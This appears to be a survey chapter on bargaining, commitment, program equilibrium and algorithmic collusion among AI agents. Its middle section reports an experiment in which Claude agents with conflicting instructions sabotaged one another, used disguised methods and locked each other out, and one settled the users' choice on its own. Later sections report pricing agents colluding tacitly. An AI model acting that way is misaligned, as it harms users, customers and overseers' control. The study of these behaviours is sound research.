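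They could each write down a price, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. If both were honest, they would make every worthwhile trade. But suppose that the seller is honest and the object is worth 0.6 to the buyer. An honest bid of 0.6 succeeds 60% of the time at an average price of 0.45, for an expected profit of 0.09. A bid of 0.4 succeeds only 40% of the time, but the average price is 0.3 and the expected profit is 0.12. The buyer therefore bids low, and the seller has the same reason to ask for too much. In one equilibrium of this game, they choose

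seller's price: 2*s*/3 + 1/4

buyer's price: 2*b*/3 + 1/12

With these prices, the buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value *b* exceeds the seller's value *s* by at least 1/4. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade that would have benefited both.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other bargaining procedure has a higher expected gain in this example. Let *d* be the difference *b* − *s*. The average gains are

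all worthwhile trades: ∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* from 0 to 1 = 1/6

trades with *d* of at least 1/4: ∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

The best procedure therefore captures about 84% of the possible gain. It misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

Myerson and Satterthwaite used the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure. For any way of bargaining, one can imagine a mediator who asks both people for their values and then carries out their equilibrium strategies for them. If someone could gain by lying to the mediator, they could also have gained by changing their strategy in the original game, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to study procedures in which honesty is each person's best choice. In this example, a procedure that made every worthwhile trade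 would have to give each person an expected profit of 1/6 to keep them honest. Those profits total 1/3, which is more than the 1/6 that the trades create on average.

The general theorem is that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade if the ranges of possible values overlap, any value in each range is possible, both people take part voluntarily, and nobody subsidises them. Under these conditions, better negotiating skill can't eliminate missed trades, because they result from the incentive to misstate private values.

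The theorem's conditions do not always hold. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The original theorem also assumes that people's willingness to pay does not depend on how much money they have. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) showed that full efficiency is sometimes possible when it does. A later version of the paper cites several results showing that the efficiency loss disappears as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

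Real traders may also misjudge each other. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, analysed traders who use a simplified model of the other side. Traders who expected the other side to name prices at random bargained too aggressively and lost much of the gain. Others expected to meet these aggressive traders, so they were more accommodating, and in the midpoint game they did better than the theorem allows for traders in equilibrium. Crawford also found that full efficiency is still impossible if the procedure must make honesty each trader's best choice.

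What agents should know about each other is still an open question. The winning project at the 2026 summer school proposed studying whether changing what agents know in one-off bargaining could make both sides better off.

### Negotiators trained on human play

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues built an early negotiating agent. They collected conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls without knowing how much the other valued each item. They trained a neural network to imitate these conversations, then used reinforcement learning to train it to earn more points. The trained agents bargained harder and sometimes pretended to want a worthless item so they could later concede it, a tactic nobody had programmed. The researchers kept one of the two agents fixed during reinforcement learning because the agents drifted away from English if both kept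 learning.

Other researchers used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players need allies to advance, but promises aren't binding. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent by self-play in a version without messages. Its style of play was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. In a two-player version, where an agent doesn't need to fit in with others' conventions, the same method produced superhuman play.

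Meta's Cicero, described in *Science* in 2022, combined a language model with a planning system that predicted what people would do. In 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Cicero was a major advance, but its scores are weaker evidence of bargaining skill than they appear, because *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that it won mainly through good strategy and was still limited at persuasion.

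### Negotiation by language models

General-purpose language models can negotiate without special training, but early agents did not do so reliably. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents. The agents had to haggle over fruit, organise a strike or negotiate an alliance between villages, in unfamiliar situations and often with unfamiliar partners. They averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent that the organisers had designed to act rationally.

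Before the contest, the organisers labelled each situation with the skills it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that required skills such as negotiation or persuasion. All the agents used Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, which sometimes lost track of its goals or failed to produce a meaningful reply. Several teams also said their agents did much better in the practice situations. The contest therefore shows that clever prompts and supporting software could not make up for a weak model, but it provides little evidence about the models of 2026.

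*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports a larger competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated with one another well over 100,000 times. Warm agents, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, reached more deals and did well overall, while dominant agents tended to claim a larger share. These are correlations, and the same instructions might work differently with people or other models. Still, the results suggest that an agent can be friendly without getting its owner a worse deal.

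An agent can reach a deal and still do badly if it doesn't look for a better one. Microsoft researchers tested this in 2025 in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search system showed them the right businesses, but did much worse when they had more options to consider. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as having a better product. A buyer's bargaining power depends on its alternatives, so an agent that stops at the first offer gives up most of that power.

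In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents bought and sold real possessions on behalf of the company's employees and completed many deals without human help. But employees with a stronger model got better terms, and those with a weaker one did not seem to notice. A count of failed negotiations would miss this loss. The difference in terms is an example of agentic inequality, and users may find it hard to correct because they rarely see what another agent would have got for them.

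### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents working on the same computer system may not be able to leave a negotiation the way a buyer in a shop can, if each has instructions to change the system in a different way. After seeing similar behaviour in real use, Anthropic tested such a case in an experiment published in August 2026.

Each episode had three copies of one Claude model, each with its own virtual machine. All three had to rewrite the same program, the backend of a service on a fourth machine, but each had instructions to use a different programming language (Rust, Go and TypeScript in the reported examples). None of the agents initially knew the others existed. The researchers watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

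The agents could not easily divide what they were bargaining over, because the service needed one working version. If they kept replacing one another's work, none of them would have a usable service. One Mythos Preview agent recognised this danger but treated it as a possible reason to lock the others out.

Agents running every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, using increasingly aggressive and sometimes disguised methods. Anthropic sorted the endings into three kinds:

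- Force: one agent locked the others out of the system.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents gave up and refused to continue the conflict.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end it, for example by standing down.

Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes, whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or remained unsettled. Agents running Opus 4.8 or either of the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

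The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes with each Mythos model, one agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. The final result would not show the damage done before the truce, and that damage could matter a great deal in a real system. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, because they can also take forceful action more quickly.

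In many of the successful episodes, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left messages in shared files, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. These conflicts differ from Fearon's account of private information, because the agents had no obvious reason to hide their instructions at the start. They could probably have avoided much of the conflict by asking why somebody else was changing the program. Anthropic attributed the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

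In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one case, the Rust agent proposed objective tests that it expected to win, and warned in its reasoning against being seen as "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions. The contest ended the conflict, but choosing the tests was a bargaining move, much like choosing between total welfare and equality in the project example. The contest also settled a question that the users might have wanted to decide, since one of them may have had a good reason for choosing Go that was unrelated to speed.

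All three agents in each episode were copies of one model, which probably made it easier for them to accept the same contest as fair. Agents from different companies could have different ideas of fairness, and their owners could have told them not to give way.

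## Commitments and institutions

The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result when they lost their contest, though nothing forced them to. But an agent that expects its rivals to ignore the result has little reason to take part. Fearon's rising power has the same problem, since it can't secure peace with a promise it will later have no reason to keep.

A commitment is credible if others have good reason to expect the agent to carry it out, even though breaking it may by then benefit the agent more. Dafoe and colleagues describe devices that make an agent keep a commitment by removing an option or penalizing it. An invading army that burns its boats, for example, removes its option to retreat. A commitment is unilateral if one agent can make it alone and multilateral if several have to consent. Either kind can be unconditional or depend on what others do.

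| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | A large firm adopts a technical standard, whatever its rivals do. | A US state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. |
| **Multilateral** | Two firms sign a contract to share the rent on a building. | An insurer and a customer sign a contract that pays out only after a fire. |

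In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate is useless, because the other player can then defect and earn 5. A promise to cooperate only if the other player does would solve the dilemma, but the players move at the same time, so it isn't obvious how one move could depend on the other.

### Programs that read each other's code

Players could do this by submitting computer programs instead of moves. Each program receives the other's source code as input, then cooperates or defects. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004) introduced the term for a Nash equilibrium between such programs. His example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Other researchers had found this program as early as 1984.

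If both players submit this program, each earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The payoffs are unchanged and the players meet only once, but a player who changes its program now also changes its opponent's move.

Programs of this kind can support many other outcomes. For example, two players could both submit a program that makes one of them always cooperate and the other cooperate 60% of the time, and that defects against any other program. They would earn 1.8 and 3.8 on average, and both would accept this because they would otherwise earn 1. The players therefore still have an equilibrium selection problem.

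The copy-only program also fails if the two texts differ in any way. Both programs defect if one player types an extra space or writes "if the programs are different, defect, and otherwise cooperate", as Oesterheld explained in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, pointed out that the same happens if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python. Players who can talk beforehand could agree on an exact text, but separate companies are unlikely to produce identical software by chance.

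Looser matching is easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner contained those words but defected.

### Cooperation by proof

A better program would look at what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

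Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although their reasoning seems circular because each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. The proof relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can prove that conditional from FairBot's code, because if a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. A proof of P therefore exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

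The proof does not depend on the spacing or the programming language. FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects, as long as its formal system proves only true statements. But the designer has to choose the right statement for the program to try to prove. A program that defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, will defect against a copy of itself by the same reasoning.

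As described, FairBot might search for a proof forever. Critch showed that the method still works if each program checks only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, earning 3 when it could have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators but cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself.

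### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run the opponent's code and copy whatever the opponent does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, the program simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies the result.

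When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of them cooperates unconditionally. Every program further up the chain then copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate. With ε at 0.05, this takes 19 simulations on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with each simulation taking the place of a round.

The chance of unconditional cooperation has to be small, or opponents will exploit it. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability *q*, choosing afresh in each simulation. With the customary payoffs, its average payoff is

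1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*²

If ε is 0.05, always defecting earns 1.2 and always cooperating earns 3. Always cooperating is the best reply as long as ε is at most 1/3.

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that FairBot and the simulating program also cooperate with each other, so two designers who choose different methods can still get their programs to cooperate. Neither program cooperates with the copy-only program.

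These programs need different kinds of access to their opponents. The copy-only program compares its opponent's text with its own. FairBot has to prove things about its opponent's code, which would be difficult or impossible with a large neural network. The simulating program must be able to run its opponent on chosen inputs, but doesn't need to analyze its code. All of them rely on the opponent's owner to deploy the same program that was shown.

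Owners may not want to give this access. Oesterheld noted that trading firms keep their programs secret because competitors could use them to make money at the firms' expense. A charity that used an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities would have more reason to publish its code.

Simulation is also harder with more than two players. A program may simulate two others, and each of those simulations may start two more. With ε at 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the total can grow without limit. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) obtained a much wider range of equilibria by letting all the programs see the same random numbers. They also proved that without this shared randomness, simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can.

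### Racing to commit first

The power to commit may also make conflict more likely. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would have worse consequences, even if the other side made the threat purely to exploit this tendency. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment, and the pressure to commit early leaves less time to think.

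In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses a different formula. When they meet years later, each treats the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and their commitments lead them into all-out war.

In the two-project example from the last section, if agent 1 visibly commits first, it can expect agent 2 to give way, and it earns 9 instead of the 7 it averages when both agents are flexible.

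If neither agent can see the other's choice, committing is risky because two rigid agents earn nothing. Agent 1 benefits from committing only if agent 2 is rigid with a probability below 2/7, and agent 2 benefits only if agent 1 is rigid with a probability below 1/4. In one equilibrium, agent 2 is rigid 2/7 of the time and agent 1 is rigid 1/4 of the time, so they clash 1/14 of the time, or about 7%. Fear of a clash therefore weakens the race to commit but doesn't end it. A 7% risk of a clash may be tolerable in a joint project, but not if the clash would be a war.

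One objection is that agents clever enough to be dangerous would foresee the disaster. Kokotajlo replied that they may have to commit before they are that clever, because waiting to learn more gives the other side time to commit. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answered that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. He also said he was not certain the problem was big.

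*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, claimed that a superintelligent system could resist the pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and made a weaker claim instead, that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. Other writers have suggested a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, so that agents could withdraw after seeing what others had done. This would help only if everyone adopted the rule, and even then agents might race over who makes the final decision.

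### Making failure less costly

Owners can try to make clashes between their agents less harmful instead of preventing every clash. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to do this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every owner at least as well off as before, however the agents would have played. The owners therefore don't need to predict which equilibrium the agents will choose.

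Suppose the owners in the two-project example find a fallback project worth 4 to agent 1's owner and 2 to agent 2's, which is worse for each of them than either main project but better than nothing. They could agree to carry it out whenever both agents are rigid. But this makes a clash less harmful, so the agents have more reason to be rigid. In the corresponding equilibrium, the agents clash a third of the time, and both owners end up worse off than with no fallback.

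Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach, the owners would tell their agents to bargain exactly as they would have without the fallback, treating a clash as worth nothing. If the agents clash, the owners carry out the fallback.

| | Chance of a clash | Owner 1's average | Owner 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 7% | 6.43 | 3.75 |
| Agents take the fallback into account | 33% | 5.67 | 3.50 |
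| Agents bargain as before | 7% | 6.71 | 3.89 |

The improvement depends on the agents following this instruction. An owner could gain by secretly telling its agent about the fallback, because the agent could then bargain more rigidly, so each side needs a way to check the other's instructions. The owners also have to agree on a fallback, which may require bargaining too, although they have less to lose if they disagree. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

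### Contracts, gifts and sanctions

Contracts change the payoffs of a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players could agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2.5 points. A lone defector then keeps 2.5 of its 5 points, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 2.5, more than the 1 it would get by also defecting. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does.

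*Get It in Writing* (2022), by Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lets learning agents voluntarily agree to binding transfers of reward under stated conditions. The paper proves that if the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium in which all threats are credible gives the highest possible total reward. This is stronger than the folk theorem, which allows bad equilibria as well as good ones. However, one party may still keep most of the gain.

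Researchers tested contracts in simple payoff-table games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. An agent can't judge a contract until it knows how everyone will behave under it, so the researchers first trained the agents to act under many different contracts and then to choose one. Their results suggest that self-interested learners can solve social dilemmas without being trained to value others' welfare, but the simulations enforced every contract perfectly.

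An agent could also give part of its reward to another. In the prisoner's dilemma, promised gifts do not produce cooperation if each player can commit to them alone, because each then has a reason to adjust its promise to its own advantage. Later theories therefore require both sides to accept a contract, or build up payments in small steps. Gifts can be more useful in games like the stag hunt, where players need reassurance more than a change of incentives. Wang and colleagues found in 2021 that learners in such games reached the better equilibrium more often if they could give each other rewards.

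Sanctions have a different weakness because somebody has to impose them. If fining an overharvester takes time, each player would rather leave it to someone else, so punishment becomes another social dilemma. The envious agents in Harvest fined others readily because their rewards fell when they had less than others. In 2021, Vinitsky and colleagues let agents see every punishment in the group, learn from this which behaviour the group disapproved of, and earn a reward for punishing in line with the others. Shared norms emerged, but again partly because the designers had given the agents a motive to punish.

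### Comparing mechanisms for language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several of these devices with the same language models. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name a price and the one who names the lower price gets a bonus. They told each of six models to maximise its own points, and tested every combination of models under these mechanisms:

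- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners every round but can see a new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: players can let a third party move for them, under a published plan such as "cooperate if everyone has delegated, and otherwise defect".
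- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on their actions.

In theory, all of these can sustain full cooperation among self-interested players, at least when players can see enough of one another's history and care enough about the future. Universal defection is also an equilibrium. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

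| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the newer models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. This suggests that good behaviour by default is not a reliable substitute for a mechanism, at least when users tell models to pursue their own score.

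The right-hand column may give too optimistic a picture, because the models did not learn during selection and part of the improvement came from dropping models that handled a mechanism badly. Still, it shows that when owners switch to better-earning models, cooperation survives under these mechanisms but dies out without one. Repetition is especially encouraging because it needs no outside enforcer.

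The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, so a group often needed only one member that could design a good mediator or contract. The weaker models often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts.

Average earnings with contracts were high but unevenly divided. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. As in Project Deal, agents can all reach agreements while some do badly for their owners.

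The software carried out all contracts and mediators' plans exactly, so the results show how well models use a trustworthy institution, but not how to build one. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle long records better.

### Reputation for agents that can start again

Reputation was the least effective mechanism. Surprisingly, the models cooperated less when they had fuller records, which should help players tell a cheat from someone who defected to punish a cheat. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

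This would reward an agent for wiping its record. An owner can restart an agent under a new name in seconds, while a person can't easily escape their reputation among people who know them. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied the same problem among people on the internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They concluded that if people can easily change names, communities have to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient because most newcomers may be honest.

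In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cheats a cooperative partner gains 2 points and can then change its name. Suppose everyone defects in a newcomer's first two rounds, so that the newcomer earns 1 point in each instead of 3. If a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, changing its name loses the cheat 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 = 3.42 points, which is more than it gained by cheating. One round of defection would take away only 1.8 points, too little to deter cheating. But honest newcomers and their partners also earn 1 point instead of 3 in each of the two rounds.

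Friedman and Resnick's alternative was a trusted body that gives each person one name they can't replace. For AI agents, that name could refer to a single running copy, the underlying model or the owner. If it refers to a running copy, the owner can start another to get a new name. If it refers to the model, millions of users share one record, and each has little reason to protect it. Tying the name to the owner avoids both problems, since the owner chooses the agent's instructions and can pay compensation, but it requires a way to verify who owns each agent. The identity protocols that the Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund could provide that verification.

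Copying may also make an agent's track record more informative. If two agents run the same model with the same instructions, the behaviour of one is good evidence about the other, even if the other has not yet interacted with anyone. This evidence weakens as their instructions diverge.

### Program games with learning agents

Researchers have now tried repetition, reputation, mediation, contracts, gifts and sanctions with learning agents or language models. Work on program equilibrium has remained mostly theoretical. In 2022, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* identified only one published work that applied machine learning to it, a 2020 paper by Hutter. That paper used Oesterheld's simulating program and left only a few numbers for the learner to set. In 2025, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs that read each other, which is closer to how companies might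 use the idea. Tewolde and colleagues list such games as a possible addition to CoopEval. The arguments described here about commitment races and safe Pareto improvements are also theoretical.

Trained agents are unlikely to have complete access to each other's workings, so the theory also has to cover partial knowledge. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studied agents that see only a number measuring how similar they are. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gave each program a set of probabilities for which program its opponent might be. These can reveal anything from the opponent's exact program to nothing at all. If they reveal nothing, the players face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

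In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs became more common. They see this as a reason for caution as well as hope, because a designer who relies on AI agents to check one another may want to limit what the agents can learn about each other.

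## Collusion and other unwanted coordination

Collusion is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others. Sellers who all keep their prices high have solved a social dilemma among themselves, but their customers pay more. Customers rely on sellers not to cooperate in this way, just as a designer who has AI agents check one another relies on the agents not to cooperate. Learning agents have repeatedly kept prices high together in experiments, so the failures described so far can't mean that such agents are unable to coordinate.

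Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate and reach an agreement, for example on a minimum price. It is tacit if each party keeps its price high without an agreement, because of how it expects the others to behave. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements. Pricing software that colludes tacitly could therefore raise prices without violating antitrust rules.

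### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers of similar products. Suppose it has 100 potential customers and each unit costs 1 to supply. Their demand formula then gives a competitive price of about 1.47, at which each seller earns 22 per round. If both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist owning both firms would choose, each earns 34. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92 earns 41, and the other earns 20. The sellers meet repeatedly and see each other's past prices, so by the folk theorem, high prices can be an equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough.

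Each seller used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price in each situation. The sellers could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After each round, a seller revised one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

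The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ is the discount factor. The sellers first chose prices at random, then gradually moved to the prices with the highest estimates. They knew nothing about the market in advance and could not send messages.

The researchers measured the result with

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

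The gain was between 70% and 90% over a wide range of learning settings. In the main experiment it was 85%, or about 32 per round in the example above. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds, although prices started to rise much earlier.

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies. The other seller cut its price too, for instance from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The seller that had cut its price first lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Sellers with no memory, which can't punish a price cut, charged close to the competitive price, and so did sellers that gave little weight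 to future profit. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

### A threat, or a failure to explore?

Sellers can keep prices high without threatening to punish undercutting if they never learn that undercutting is profitable. Suppose a Q-learning seller with no memory tried a price of 1.66 only while its rival was charging 1.47, and earned 20. Both sellers later settle on 1.92 and each earns 34. Cutting its price to 1.66 would now earn the seller 41, but Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price just charged, so the seller's estimate for 1.66 remains low.

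Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that Q-learners can get stuck at high prices in this way. By the same argument, Q-learners can also get stuck at the competitive price, depending on which prices they happen to try. One of the paper's proofs considers only runs in which every seller picks the high price throughout the exploration phase, which would be very rare if that phase is long. That proof therefore shows that sellers can get stuck at the high price, but gives little indication of how often they do.

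Two similar learners may also make the same errors at the same time. The economists Banchio and Mantegazza showed that Q-learners' mistaken estimates can move together, so that both sellers keep returning to high prices. They called this spontaneous coupling. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), they also proved that this kind of collusion disappears if the sellers update their estimates for all prices after every round. This requires enough information about demand to work out what the other prices would have earned.

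Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied by separating genuine collusion, which a threat of punishment sustains, from spurious collusion, in which sellers have missed a chance to earn more. They compared two ways of exploring in a market with a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Some sellers began with payoff estimates that were far too high and tried a new price only when the current one fell short of its estimate. They settled well above cost even without memory. Sellers that tried prices at random ended up at 1.07 without memory, the lowest available price above cost. With memory, they charged high prices only if they gave enough weight to future profits. Poor exploration therefore explains some of the high prices in the literature, but it does not easily explain why prices in these experiments depended on memory and the weight placed on future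 profits.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reopened the dispute in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the 2020 market, found the same response to a price cut, and then forced one seller to raise its price instead. The rival cut its own price in 960 of the pairs, just as it would have after being undercut. This looks odd for a punishment, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because some standard threats in game theory punish any departure from the agreed price, up or down. Calvano and colleagues had already noted this, though they too found it puzzling that learners would come to behave this way.

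Cheating was often profitable, which is a more serious problem for the punishment account. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, close to the 2020 result, but in that test the learned strategy resumes after one round. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible series of prices against each fixed rival, which raised profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one of the pairs, at least one seller could have gained by changing its strategy. The trained sellers also responded badly to real threats, cutting their price even against a program that punishes a price cut forever.

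In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, both sellers were playing a best reply to each other in about half of the runs, and the average loss from not playing a best reply was only 0.2%. Training may account for part of the difference. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of their sellers for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts, whereas the 2020 sellers trained until their strategies had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. The new audit included only five pairs trained in the original way.

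The two teams also interpret one finding in opposite ways. In roughly nine runs out of ten, the sellers eventually return to their usual prices from any starting point. Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign that the sellers can restart cooperation after a price war. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso objected that such sellers would return after any disturbance, so the return isn't evidence of a threat to punish price cuts. But after a small forced cut in the 2020 experiment, both sellers cut their prices further before recovering, which is hard to explain as a drift back. The high prices are well established, but it is now much less certain that punishment sustains them.

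Both teams found that collusion among Q-learners depends heavily on which learners are paired. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. As the sellers kept learning, it rose again in less than a tenth of the original time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-paired sellers with learning switched off, the price increase, measured on a similar scale, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. As in Hanabi, the convention each pair had learned was of little use with an unfamiliar partner.

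### Language-model sellers

Few shops could wait hundreds of thousands of rounds for their software to learn, but language models can start setting prices immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put these models in the same kind of market. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues claim to be the first to study this experimentally.

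Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion and no hint that the competitor was also a program. The agents couldn't communicate with each other, yet prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference to prices. One version told the agents to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, and the other reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones and brought total profits close to the monopoly level. A shop owner could easily write the first version without meaning any harm.

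Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran it from there. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that concern about price wars can raise prices, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so this concern may explain only part of the agents' behavior. The results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

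In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that could sell several products avoided competing by dividing the market among themselves.

The sellers in these experiments were usually very similar, but real competitors may not be. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied them one feature at a time. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

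| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
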